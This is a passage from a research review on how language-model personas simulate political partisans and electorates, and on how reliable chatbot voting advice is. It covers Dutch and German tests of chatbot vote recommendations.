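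The questionnaire gave different rates, with 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents saying they would follow a member of the other party when all three layers were removed. The Republican figure is close to the 20% from 2012, while the Democratic one is 13 points above its benchmark. The comparison is loose because stated willingness to follow someone differs from a record of whom people follow, and neither legislators nor people who follow politicians are typical users.

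The difference in how strongly Democratic and Republican agents favour their own side is also doubtful. It resembles the 2012 data, but Michailidis and colleagues cite a field experiment on Twitter in which Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side about equally. Michailidis and colleagues don't recommend any version of the persona as correct. No version matched all the benchmarks, so a researcher who checked only one could have approved a persona that fails others.

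### What the design leaves out about moderates

Some respondents were independents, and their personas include this. But the questionnaire compares an agent's own party with the other party, so it gives no score for an agent who belongs to neither. The E–I index also excludes independents because it counts only ties among Democrats and Republicans.

The data include party members who call themselves moderate but group them with everyone else in their party. The experiment never removes the statement about ideology, so it can't show how the word "moderate" affects an answer. It also can't show whether a moderate Democrat's persona is more distorted than a strong liberal's. Researchers could fill much of this gap with the same survey by reporting separate results for moderates, with and without the ideology statement.

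### The salience account and the soccer test

Michailidis and colleagues offer salience, or how much something is on a person's mind, as a possible explanation for the exaggeration. A survey asks everyone for a position on every question, whether or not they care about it. Someone who hasn't thought about the National Rifle Association for years may still give it a 5 on the thermometer. That passing answer becomes the statement "You hate the NRA" in the persona, and the agent receives it as an instruction every time it reads a post or considers a new account to follow.

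To test whether other interests would dilute the politics, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. This didn't change political segregation under any version of the persona. As political statements were removed from the personas, agents began to sort themselves by their feelings about soccer, but this sorting soon levelled off and never became as strong as political sorting.

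This partly fits the salience account, since the remaining statements gained influence when others were removed. But one sentence is a weak intervention in a persona with several political statements. And if the only problem were that every statement is always active, a strong feeling about soccer should divide agents about as much as a party label does. Models have presumably learned from their training text that Americans choose whom they spend time with by party far more than by sport.

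A more direct test would add how much each respondent cares. The personas already include some of this information, such as political engagement and the problems the respondent considers most important, but it wasn't enough to prevent the exaggeration. Adding "You never talk about politics" might even backfire, because mentioning the topic can make it more prominent. The researchers suggest building personas from interviews instead, since people mostly bring up what matters to them.

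### What a party label changes inside a model

A language model represents each word internally as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) examined how these points move when the model is given a political persona. They compared the results from two one-sentence system prompts, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican", with those from an empty system prompt.

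To find the direction from "bad" to "good", the study took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted the numbers for each negative word from those for its positive opposite, and averaged the differences. It found 33 such directions, including one from "conservative" to "liberal", and measured where 9,493 common words fell along each.

In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, a word's position on the political line was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad line (0.02). With the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and the conservative persona had the same effect for words nearer "conservative" (0.79). Each one-sentence persona tied moral approval to its political side across thousands of words, most of which have no obvious connection with politics.

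Kozlowski and colleagues tested eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and found that the differences between the two personas were very similar from model to model (average correlation 0.84). These differences also resembled those between simple word models that the researchers had trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (average correlation 0.64). So the persona seems to bring out associations that real partisan writers use. This may contribute to the exaggeration, because people who write campaign emails aren't representative of their party's voters.

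The changes also affect the model's answers. The researchers pushed the model's internal state along one line, such as soft–hard, and measured how its ratings of words changed on another, such as good–bad. When two lines were more closely aligned under one persona than the other, this side effect was usually larger under that persona too (correlation 0.69).

They also trained three kinds of classifier to read from the model's internal state whether an action was morally acceptable, using everyday examples and no persona. When they applied these classifiers to contested actions that conservatives tend to defend, the typical probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one. Judgments about everyday right and wrong hardly moved. (An AI model, not a survey, decided which side would endorse each contested action.)

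This may help explain why the agents in the survey experiment condemned the other party's character even without the hate lists. If a party label makes one side "good" throughout the model, the agents would judge the other side's traits harshly without being told to. The link is only a guess, because Kozlowski and colleagues put ideology and party in the same sentence and tested different models. They also have no comparable measurement from real partisans, so a correlation of 0.75 shows a strong effect but can't show whether it is exaggerated. It would be useful to test a moderate persona, which they did not try, to see whether "Respond as an American moderate" leaves the political and moral lines unrelated or correlated in one direction.

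### Views that are typical but rare

A party label can bring partisan associations to mind without explaining why the answers go further than the party's real supporters do. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, borrow an explanation from psychology. People often judge a group by what sets it apart from other groups instead of by what most of its members are like. A trait a is representative of a group when this ratio is high:

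P(a | group) / P(a | other group)

If 5% of one party's supporters hold a view and 1% of the other's do, the view is five times as common in the first party. A view that 60% of one party and 40% of the other hold is only 1.5 times as common. Someone who judges by this ratio will think the first view is typical of the party, although 95% of its supporters don't hold it. Red hair is a standard example. Only about 10% of Irish people have it, but it is central to the stereotype because under 2% of the world's population does.

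Jeoung and colleagues took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, on topics such as health insurance and defence spending. Most use a scale from 1 (the Democratic end) to 7 (the Republican end). Respondents had stated their own positions and where they thought each party stood. The researchers asked six models where each party stood, usually 20 times each. The models weren't playing personas, so the results concern what they associate with a party. A persona prompt may draw on those associations.

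The researchers measured exaggeration with a number, γ, which for Republicans works as follows:

Predicted position = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

γ is 0 when a prediction is accurate and 1 when it overshoots by the full gap between the parties' averages. On defence spending, Republicans averaged 4.69 and Democrats 3.68. People placed the Republican Party at 5.12, a γ of about 0.4, while GPT-4 placed it at 6.05, a γ of about 1.3.

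Averaged over the topics, γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66 for the six models and was 0.44 for people. The human average depends heavily on one question about women's rights, where the parties were so close that a small misplacement gives a very large γ. Without that question, the human average drops to about 0.13, while GPT-4's rises from about 0.9 to 1.0. Random sampling doesn't explain GPT-4's errors, since they barely changed as the temperature rose from 0 to 2. At every temperature, GPT-4 placed Democrats roughly 1.4 to 1.5 points too far left and Republicans about half a point too far right.

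Some of this exaggeration may be accurate, though. A model presumably describes the parties as they are now, while the survey averages seem to pool answers from many years between 1948 and 2020, a period in which American parties moved apart. People asked where the parties stood gave more moderate answers than the model, but they were describing the parties of their own day. A party's politicians can also be further from the centre than its voters, so "Where is the Republican Party?" may have a different correct answer from "Where are Republicans?"

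The evidence that representativeness causes the overshoot is weaker. Jeoung and colleagues fit a second number, ε, that multiplies the ratio for the most typical answers, and they treat a positive value as a sign of representativeness. But ε is positive whenever a model overshoots, whatever the reason.

On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4 but the most representative was 6, and the largest overshoot among four models was 2.01 points. On the liberal–conservative scale, 6 was both the most common and the most representative answer, and the largest overshoot was 0.89. The overshoot was larger where the two answers differed, as the theory predicts, but this compares only two questions. A better test would check whether the overshoot grows with the ratio across all ten.

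### Do warnings help?

People can correct this kind of error once they know about it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. They either explained the bias before asking the question, asked the model to give reasons for its answer, or showed the model its first answer along with the explanation and asked for a revision.

The results were scored with an index called κ. It takes the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's replies and divides that answer's Republican-to-Democrat ratio by the share of real Republicans who chose it. A high κ means the model relies on an answer that is distinctive of Republicans but uncommon among real ones.

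| Model | Original prompt | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Much of the first four models' enormous apparent improvement may be an artifact of the number of runs. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add one to every count. If a model gives the same answer for Republicans in all 20 runs and never gives it for Democrats, the ratio is (20 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 21. With five runs, the same pattern would give a ratio of 6, lower by a factor of 3.5.

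On five of GPT-4's ten topics, asking for reasons lowered κ by that factor, to within rounding. On health insurance, for example, κ fell from 112.33 to 32.09, and the warning also lowered it to 32.09. This is probably because the researchers ran the changed prompts five times each and GPT-4 kept giving the same answers. A real change in the model's opinions would be unlikely to produce the same factor so often.

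The index is also a poor measure of distance, because a model that always places Republicans at 7 can have the same ratio as one that always places them at 5. Comparing the average placements before and after each warning, over equal numbers of runs, would show whether the prompts helped. For now, the evidence that they reduce stereotyping is weak.

### Agents built from people's posts

Another way to avoid crude labels is to show the model what a person has written. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had posted about the 2024 presidential election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to posts that these users had answered. In one condition, the model got only a number for the user's political leaning. In the other, it got the username, the profile text and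 30 past posts, with no stated leaning.

With the posts, the agents supported their assigned side more often. DeepSeek V3's replies for Republican users supported the Republicans about 45% of the time when it had only the user's political leaning, and 95% when it had the posts. But the agents often exaggerated the style of the people they were imitating. About 4% of the real pro-Democratic replies contained a hashtag, compared with 71% of DeepSeek's. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often as in real replies, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic by an automatic measure, and the Gemini-family models exceeded that rate once they had the posts.

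In one exchange, the original post scolded people who wouldn't vote for Biden. The real user disagreed and warned against voting for him. The agent opened with "Exactly!" and then called Biden a menace, so it had the partisan tone but claimed to agree with a post it was contradicting.

Nudo and colleagues report that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. That may not hold for exaggeration in general, since GPT-4's placements were further off for Democrats than for Republicans in Jeoung and colleagues' data. Nudo and colleagues' setup also encourages partisan replies, because all the sample posts come from a collection about the election and the prompt tells the model to take its tone and priorities from the user's ideology and values. The salience problem seen with survey answers therefore applies to posts too, and someone who posts about politics once a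 week and about gardening every day would look constantly partisan.

Unlike the survey experiment, this study includes people in the middle. A classifier scored at least 50 of each user's posts as +1 (for the Republicans), −1 (for the Democrats) or 0, and users with an average between −0.25 and +0.25 counted as neutral. A neutral user might never back either side or might back both equally often. When DeepSeek was given only a user's leaning, 71% of its replies for neutral users were neutral. With the 30 posts, the share fell to 13%.

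The totals for all users show where the neutral replies went:

| Source of replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 782 | 1,877 | 1,234 |
| DeepSeek V3 with leaning only | 580 | 2,116 | 1,197 |
| DeepSeek V3 with past posts | 2,468 | 293 | 1,130 |

Nearly half of the real users' replies were neutral, compared with fewer than 8% of DeepSeek's when it had past posts. DeepSeek wrote more than three times as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users and slightly fewer pro-Republican ones, so it did not simply make everyone more partisan, which should have increased both. The other five models also wrote at least twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users and fewer pro-Republican ones.

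These totals could come from a leftward shift among the neutral users, or from a sample in which most users leaned Democratic and often replied without naming a side. A breakdown of the neutral users' replies by direction would show whether these agents moved left or moved in both directions.

### An American with no assigned party

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tested an agent with no assigned party. Its first prompt was simply "You are Sam, an American." The researchers then had GPT-4 expand the personas with a personal history, core beliefs and motivations, and gave the neutral agents news sources rated as centrist. Sam debated gun violence, climate change, illegal immigration and abortion with a Republican agent and a Democratic agent. A small model scored each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with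 a position on the topic.

Sam's scores were generally closer to the Democrat's, and the Republican drifted toward the other two as the debate went on. This is the opposite of exaggeration, so a party label doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay extreme through a long conversation. The Democrat spoke last in every round, which may have contributed to the drift. The debating models, which included Llama 3.2 and Gemma 7B, were mostly small and are now old.

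Bandaru and colleagues see Sam's position as a sign of bias in the models, though some of the lean may come from the beliefs that GPT-4 wrote for Sam. The result does resemble those from South Korea, where agents with no stated politics mostly voted progressive. But in Aldahoul and colleagues' survey comparison, the median American voter was closer to the average strong Democrat than to the average strong Republican on all four of these topics. An agent that sides mildly with the Democrats on guns or climate may therefore represent a typical voter fairly well. Judging whether Sam is biased requires knowing how far real Americans without a party lean the same way on the same questions.

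## Model-written life stories: how added detail moves the vote

GPT-4 wrote Sam's beliefs for those debates, and many larger simulations create their voters in a similar way. The designer supplies a few traits and a language model writes the rest. The invented details also determine what kind of people make up the electorate. In simulated American elections this has moved the vote toward the Democrats, even though a fuller description ought to make a simulated voter more realistic.

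### Why designers let a model fill in the gaps

A census table may show how many adults in a state are over 65 and how many are Hispanic without showing how many are both. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026) describes this as an obstacle to building realistic personas. The census also doesn't cover personality or values. A language model can easily fill in all these missing details, and the results look plausible. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that academics and companies already use such personas for surveys, marketing research and simulations of whole societies.

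The risk is easiest to see in Argyle and colleagues' formula for the simulated vote, which takes the mix of backgrounds from a survey of real people. When a model writes part of the background, only the census traits C come from data, and the model supplies the other details D:

P(V) = Σ P(V | C, D) × Q(D | C) × P(C)

Q is how often the model gives each set of details to people with those census traits. If Q is wrong, the vote total can be wrong even when the model predicts every vote correctly from the full description. Suppose a group of voters is really split evenly between the two parties, but the model writes 70% of them as Democrats. If everyone votes for their own party, the simulated group votes 70–30 for the Democrats.

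### From census traits to a biography

Li and colleagues compared four levels of detail:

| Level | What the persona contains | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Age, sex and race, for a given state | Census distributions |
| Objective | Adds income, education, marital status, household language and similar facts | A model picks from fixed options |
| Subjective | Adds personality, religion and political views | A model writes most of it freely |
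| Descriptive | A biography | A model writes it |

The study covers about a million personas, six open models and the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. In general, the more of the persona a model had written, the further the simulated vote moved toward the Democrats, although Yi-34B was an exception. With the fullest personas, the Democrats won every state in the 2024 simulation, whereas Donald Trump won the real election.

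Added detail moves the vote partly because, at the subjective level, the model that writes each persona also chooses its ideology and party. Those two facts nearly determine an American's vote, so the simulated vote mostly repeats that earlier choice.

But the drift already appears with objective personas, which contain no political views. Li and Yao took 1,000 meta and 1,000 objective personas from the same collection for each of nine states and had GPT-4.1 vote in the 2024 election, which took place after its training data ended. With the meta personas, which have only census traits, the model got eight states right, missing only Nevada. With the objective personas it got five right, and the Democratic share rose in all nine. Trump won six of these states, so the model apparently gave four of them to Kamala Harris. Something in the invented incomes, jobs and families must have moved the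 vote.

The model that wrote the personas may have made them richer or better educated than real residents, or GPT-4.1 may treat ordinary facts as signs that someone is a Democrat. Li and Yao leave both possibilities open. Giving GPT-4.1 the same kinds of facts about real residents of those states would help tell the two explanations apart.

The census-only result of eight out of nine is also less impressive than it sounds. In California, 98.2% of the personas voted for Harris and none for Trump, while the real split was 58.7% to 38.5%. Every Black persona voted for Harris, compared with 83% of real Black voters, and 75% of Native American personas chose a third party. When Li and Yao tested GPT-4.1 on 2,882 real voters described mainly by demographic traits, it predicted 61% of their votes correctly. A simple statistical model got 65%, and guessing Harris every time would have got 53%. GPT-4.1's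 predictions seem to reflect which way a state or group usually votes, but not how divided it is.

### Cheerful biographies

The wording of the personas may help explain the drift. Li and colleagues found that the more of a persona the models wrote, the more positive and subjective its language became. Instruction tuning may be responsible, because it rewards pleasant, encouraging replies and so may lead models to invent pleasant, encouraging people.

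In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) found that chat models tended to write life stories about young professionals in or near the technology industry, whatever demographics the prompt asked for. (This is Minwoo Kang of Berkeley, not the Kang who simulated South Korean elections.) In their example, a teacher's son named Alex Rivera grows up in Seattle, becomes a software engineer, mentors newcomers to coding, runs half-marathons and plays in an indie-rock band. An electorate of people like him would probably vote Democratic even if the model correctly judged how each of them would vote.

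This is only a correlation between tone and votes. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same biographies in a flat tone, or add debts, illnesses and grudges without changing the demographic facts, and see whether the votes shifted back.

### 200,000 personas take a political quiz

Two studies examined model-written personas on a much larger scale, using the Political Compass Test instead of a ballot. The test scores people from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

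The personas came from PersonaHub, a collection that language models generated from web pages. The models described people who might be associated with each text, then generated others connected to those people. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024), four small models answered all 62 statements as each of 200,000 personas. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) extended this to seven models and more than 260 million answers.

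In the first study, most personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, with a small minority in the right-authoritarian quarter. In the second study, personas from the larger models covered up to 49% of the compass, compared with 14–35% for the small ones. Personas connected with business landed further to the right than average, and those connected with history further to the left. An invented occupation can therefore change a persona's politics without any mention of a party.

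The researchers then added the words "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every persona. These are the average movements, with a plus sign for movement toward the right or toward authoritarian positions. The small-model figures come from the first study and the large-model figures from the second.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic, social | Left-libertarian label: economic, social |
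| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | +1.18, +2.26 | −2.18, −1.57 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60, +1.13 | −1.99, −1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.29, +2.44 | −0.15, +0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19, +3.20 | +0.16, +0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55, +6.88 | −1.34, −1.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67, +7.18 | −1.02, −1.90 |

The large models moved about four times as far toward the right-authoritarian corner as toward the left-libertarian one. The small models were less consistent. Zephyr moved further toward the left-libertarian side on both scales, and Mistral did so on the economic scale, although Bernardelle and colleagues summarise the first study as showing more limited movement in that direction.

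As with Törnberg and Schimmel's conservative and progressive askers, some of the asymmetry comes from the starting point. If a model's personas average −4 on the social scale, they can move 14 points toward the authoritarian end but only 6 toward the libertarian end. Llama 3.1 70B's movements of 7.18 and 1.90 would then be 51% and 32% of the available room, a much smaller difference.

Limited room can't explain movement in the wrong direction, though. In the first study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B became slightly more authoritarian when told to be left-libertarian. In the second, three of the four small models moved to the economic right, perhaps because Americans usually use "libertarian" for people who favour free markets, and a small model may react to that word more than to "left". But only one small model had moved to the economic right in the first study, which used the same four models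 and collection of personas, so details of the procedure evidently matter, perhaps including how the researchers cleaned up the descriptions.

The left-libertarian label also made some of the personas more alike, although the group was supposed to contain 200,000 different people. In the first study, the personas' average distance from the centre of the group fell from 1.52 to 0.95 for Mistral and from 1.56 to 0.83 for Qwen.

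### What the quiz can't measure

PersonaHub doesn't represent any population, and no real historians or business owners took the quiz for comparison. These results therefore don't show that the models put the personas in the wrong place, and the left-libertarian cluster isn't a forecast of how an electorate of these personas would vote. Bernardelle and colleagues treat PersonaHub as a stress test of how far a model's answers can move.

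The quiz is particularly unsuited to moderates. It offers four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option, so a persona has to take a side on all 62 statements and can reach the centre only if its answers cancel out. The quiz also reduces politics to two scales and reflects Western debates, and the researchers ran it only in English. They didn't try adding "moderate" to the personas.

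### Life stories that start from a voice

Kang and colleagues had a base model write a life story first, then worked out the demographics afterwards. This reverses the usual order, in which a trait list gives the demographics and the model fills in the rest of the person.

The base model answers ten open-ended questions from the American Voices Project, an oral-history study, starting with the person's life story. Later questions cover turning points, the neighbourhood, politics, race, health and vaccination. All the model's earlier answers stay in its context as it writes each new one. A second, instruction-tuned model discards answers that contradict earlier ones or drift into computer code, but it doesn't filter answers by opinion. This produced about 40,000 stories, averaging around 2,100 words.

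To find each storyteller's traits, GPT-4o looks for explicit statements such as a date of birth. If there are none, a model answers a demographic question 40 times as the storyteller, and the answers become probabilities. The researchers then pair every real survey respondent with a different story. The score for a pair is the product of the probabilities that the story matches each of the respondent's traits:

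w = P(age matches) × P(sex matches) × … × P(party matches)

If a story has a 50% chance of matching a respondent's age group, 80% for sex and 60% for party, its score on those three traits is the product of these probabilities, 0.24. An algorithm then pairs stories with respondents so that the total score is as high as possible. The real respondents therefore determine how many Democrats and Republicans take part, which removes the most direct way that model-written personas skew a vote.

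The stories are rambling and often politically mixed. One of the Democrats supports same-sex marriage and legal marijuana but wants smaller government and lower taxes. A young Republican from Michigan claims to be "in the American middle, well, on the republican side". Alex Rivera's story is far more fluent and much more predictable.

### How partisans see each other

Kang and colleagues tested the stories on a 2022 Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on five traits, such as honesty and intelligence. They measured hostility as the difference between supporters' and opponents' ratings of a party, on a five-point scale. Each cell below gives this difference for Democrats, then for Republicans, as the party being rated.

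| Persona | Mistral Small | Mixtral 8x22B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trait description ("You are a Republican…") | 0.44, 0.39 | 0.55, 0.63 |
| Short life story | 1.00, 1.01 | 0.71, 0.60 |
| Long interview | 1.02, 1.07 | 1.26, 1.32 |
| Real partisans | 1.63, 1.61 | 1.63, 1.61 |

Trait descriptions made the simulated partisans less hostile than real ones, whereas Michailidis and colleagues' personas, built directly from survey answers, had made them more hostile. The difference may be due to the models, since Kang and colleagues used base models for these answers. The long interviews brought hostility closer to the real level without reaching it. For Mistral Small, a short life story produced almost all of this improvement.

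The researchers also gave the interviews to GPT-4o, along with notes by a simulated political scientist. Its answers were far too uniform, even though the resulting differences of 1.26 and 1.49 look excellent. Dividing the difference in ratings of Democrats by its effect size gives the typical spread of answers within a party, which was 1.63 / 2.21 = 0.74 points for real people and 1.26 / 3.63 = 0.35 for GPT-4o. Even with a detailed life story in the prompt, a model can keep giving the typical answer.

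Another test examined how much partisans overestimate the other side's hostility toward them. Llama 3.1 70B's simulated partisans underestimated it when prompted with trait descriptions. When prompted with the interviews, they overestimated it, as real partisans do, but the effect among Democrats was only about a fifth of its real size.

The reported improvement of "up to 87%" in matching human answers is a best case. In the Pew survey, the long interviews came closest to the real distribution of answers in eight of ten combinations of model and party, and short life stories were closest in the other two.

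In a separate test, longer interviews worked better than shorter ones, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the richer context. But if the shorter versions used the first one, two or five questions, only the full version included the sixth, which asks directly about political views. That answer might matter more than the added length. Removing contradictory and irrelevant answers also reduced the mismatch, by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

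### The missing independents

These results don't show that life stories help with moderates or independents. About 43% of people in the Pew survey called themselves independents or "something else", but Kang and colleagues scored only the Democrats and Republicans. Their other two surveys of political attitudes recruited only partisans.

Life stories may help, because they can describe the mix of views that the word "moderate" leaves out. Researchers could test this with existing data by matching stories to Pew's independents and comparing the agents' ratings of the two parties with theirs.

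### When added detail helps

Li and Yao's other experiment added real details about each person. They asked GPT-4.1 to predict 100 Pew respondents' views on health, first from 33 background facts and then with 30 more of each person's own answers, many about vaccination habits and health beliefs. Accuracy rose on all four questions, including from 59% to 75% on whether modern medical treatments are worth their cost. Some of the added answers were close to the questions being predicted, which made the task easier.

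In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison, which they have since updated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, using the full set of questions from the American Voices Project. The model then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey.

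| Information about each person | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None (always guess the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Real people wrote the short self-descriptions, but these were no more useful than demographics. Accurate details aren't enough if they have little to do with the questions. The interviews and survey answers contained much more relevant detail, even after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the test.

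Demographic personas also tied people's attitudes too closely to their ideology, and the combined information removed about 60% of that excess. This could help with moderates who hold mixed views, but the result doesn't directly test how they answer or vote.

Minwoo Kang's *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026) argues that many failures of simulated people come from asking an assistant to play a role that a base model would handle better. The uniform life stories that chat models write support this. But Park and colleagues considerably improved an assistant model's answers by giving it real information, so the choice of model can't be the whole problem.

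Real source material can also leave a political lean in place. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the 2024 presidential election with about 330,000 agents based on real social-media users. The simulation got 47 of 51 contests right, including 35 of the 36 outside the battleground states, but it kept a partisan lean. It called one more contest correctly than the original system did, but its errors in vote share were about twice as large, so judging the two by winners alone would favor the one with less accurate vote shares.

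A designer can check the personas before any of them vote. In Kang and colleagues' collection, 53% of the storytellers have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of American adults. Matching stories to real respondents can correct much of this imbalance, and *Anamnesis* (2026), an open platform for surveys of such personas, automates the demographic balancing. Even after balancing, only a survey of real people can show whether the stories matched to rural women in their fifties contain the opinions that such women actually hold.

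## Vote advice and delegated ballots: when people rely on the output

A language model's errors can affect real votes when people ask a chatbot which party to choose or let an AI agent fill in their ballots, whereas errors in a simulated electorate give a pollster a bad estimate.

A chatbot advising a voter should name the party that best fits the person's views, while one simulating the voter should name the party the person would choose. These parties often differ, because people also vote out of habit, out of loyalty to a leader or to keep somebody else out. If a chatbot recommends the Greens to a lifelong Christian Democrat, for example, the recommendation may be good advice even though it is probably a poor prediction of that person's vote.

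### The Dutch test

On October 21, 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned voters against asking chatbots for voting advice. It had compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match people's answers to about 30 policy questions with the parties' positions. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat.

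The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains its method in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), one of its regular reports on AI. Its staff used policy statements from the two voting aids to write voter profiles that each matched a particular party. They gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the three best parties, and checked whether the advice matched the profile's party.

Sources differ on the number of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien give 200 for each party in parliament, and Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) counts 15 such parties, which would make 3,000 in total. Perhaps each voting aid supplied 1,500.

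Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that chatbots ranked either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 25%, apparently rounded down. The chatbots almost never ranked the centre-right CDA, the farmers' party BBB or two other parties first, even when a profile exactly matched the party's positions.

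The profiles weren't a sample of voters, so the results shouldn't be compared with the two favoured parties' poll ratings of 20% and 16%. If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, perfect advice would have put these two first in about 13% of cases. So at least 43% of all first recommendations named one of these two parties for a profile designed for another party. For the most lopsided chatbot, the minimum is 67%.

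The 56% figure reflects only which party the chatbot ranked first, so some of these errors may be near misses. Two left-wing parties can agree on most of the statements, and a chatbot that put the wrong one first may have put the right one second.

### Why the centre disappeared

The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV to most right-wing conservative profiles, and almost never recommended centrist parties. The authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect" (*stofzuigereffect*).

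South Korea's moderate agents had nearly all moved to one side. The Dutch chatbots shifted their advice away from the centre towards both left and right, which is harder to detect from totals. A split of 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA looks fairly balanced between right and left, even though someone with the CDA's views would almost never have seen the CDA ranked first.

Joost van der Burgt, a project manager at the authority, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick the party that seems a safe choice for one end of the spectrum, and may fail to distinguish parties with similar views. Always giving the most likely answer would make this worse. Suppose a model gives GroenLinks-PvdA a 35% chance of being the best match for a left-wing profile and divides the other 65% among four smaller parties. If it always names the most likely party, it will recommend GroenLinks-PvdA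 for every such profile.

This could explain why one party gets recommendations that should go to similar parties, but it doesn't fully explain the CDA's absence. If a profile contains exactly the CDA's positions and the model's information about those positions is correct, the CDA should be the most likely answer. The chatbots must either have had incorrect information about the party's positions or have failed to compare all the statements.

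Fame is another possible cause, since the two favoured parties led the polls and presumably appeared in much of the training text. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with much less media coverage, surprisingly often. The authority blames unverifiable data and wrong or outdated information from the internet. Giving the chatbots each party's real positions under made-up names would help separate these explanations. If the chatbots then matched the CDA's profiles to the CDA's positions, the problem would be their information or assumptions about the parties; otherwise, it would be the matching itself.

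### A German study with real respondents

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested vote advice on the views of real people, using a survey of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Respondents placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and rated each issue's importance to them from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in tables of 20 people at a time and told it to name the party each person should vote for.

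To judge the advice, they measured the congruence between each voter and each party, which is how closely the two agree on the issues the voter cares about:

Congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on it, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. Perfect agreement scores 0, and every disagreement lowers the score. The party positions come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on similar scales. The "expert model" recommends the party with the highest score out of seven.

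Take an invented voter and two invented right-wing parties:

| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More services and taxes | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Restrict immigration | 5 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Growth before climate | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Congruence with A = −(2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 1) = −12

Congruence with B = −(2 × 2 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 3) = −23

The expert model recommends Party A. If the voter had really voted for B, following this advice would have gained 11 points of congruence.

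Gemini chose the same party as the expert model for just under 70% of respondents. It chose the party they had actually voted for in just over a third of cases. Its choice had higher congruence than their actual vote for just over half of respondents and lower congruence for about 12%. The average gain in congruence, 7.84, is like moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The expected gain was 43% larger for the people least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

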